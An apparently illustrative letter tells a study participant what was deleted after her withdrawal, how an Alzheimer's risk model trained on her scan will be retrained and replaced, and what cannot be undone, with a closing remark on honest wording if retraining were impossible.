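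> Dear Ruth, Thank you for your letter of 2 March. We have deleted your scan and health data and destroyed your blood sample. The university has told us that it has deleted its copy of your scan. We have kept your name and the date you withdrew so that nobody adds you to a study again by mistake. Before you withdrew, the university used your scan and 40,000 others to train a computer model that estimates the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Deleting your scan did not change the model. The university will train a new one from the beginning without your scan, and will put it on its website in place of the old one by 30 September. One hospital has made its own version of the old model. It has agreed to replace this version by 31 December, but will keep using it until then because patients depend on it. Other people have downloaded the old model. We don't know who they are, so we can't ask them to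 stop using it. The university tested the old model and found no sign that anyone could use it to recover your scan, but no test can rule this out completely. If we learn of a problem, we will tell you. We will write in January to tell you whether the university and the hospital have met these dates. If you would rather not hear from us again, you can tell us. If you are unhappy with this reply, you can complain to our ethics committee or to the data protection regulator.

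If the university had lost access to the other scans, the centre could not honestly give the September date. It would have to tell Ruth that nobody could retrain the model, and say when the university would stop using it or why it would keep using it.
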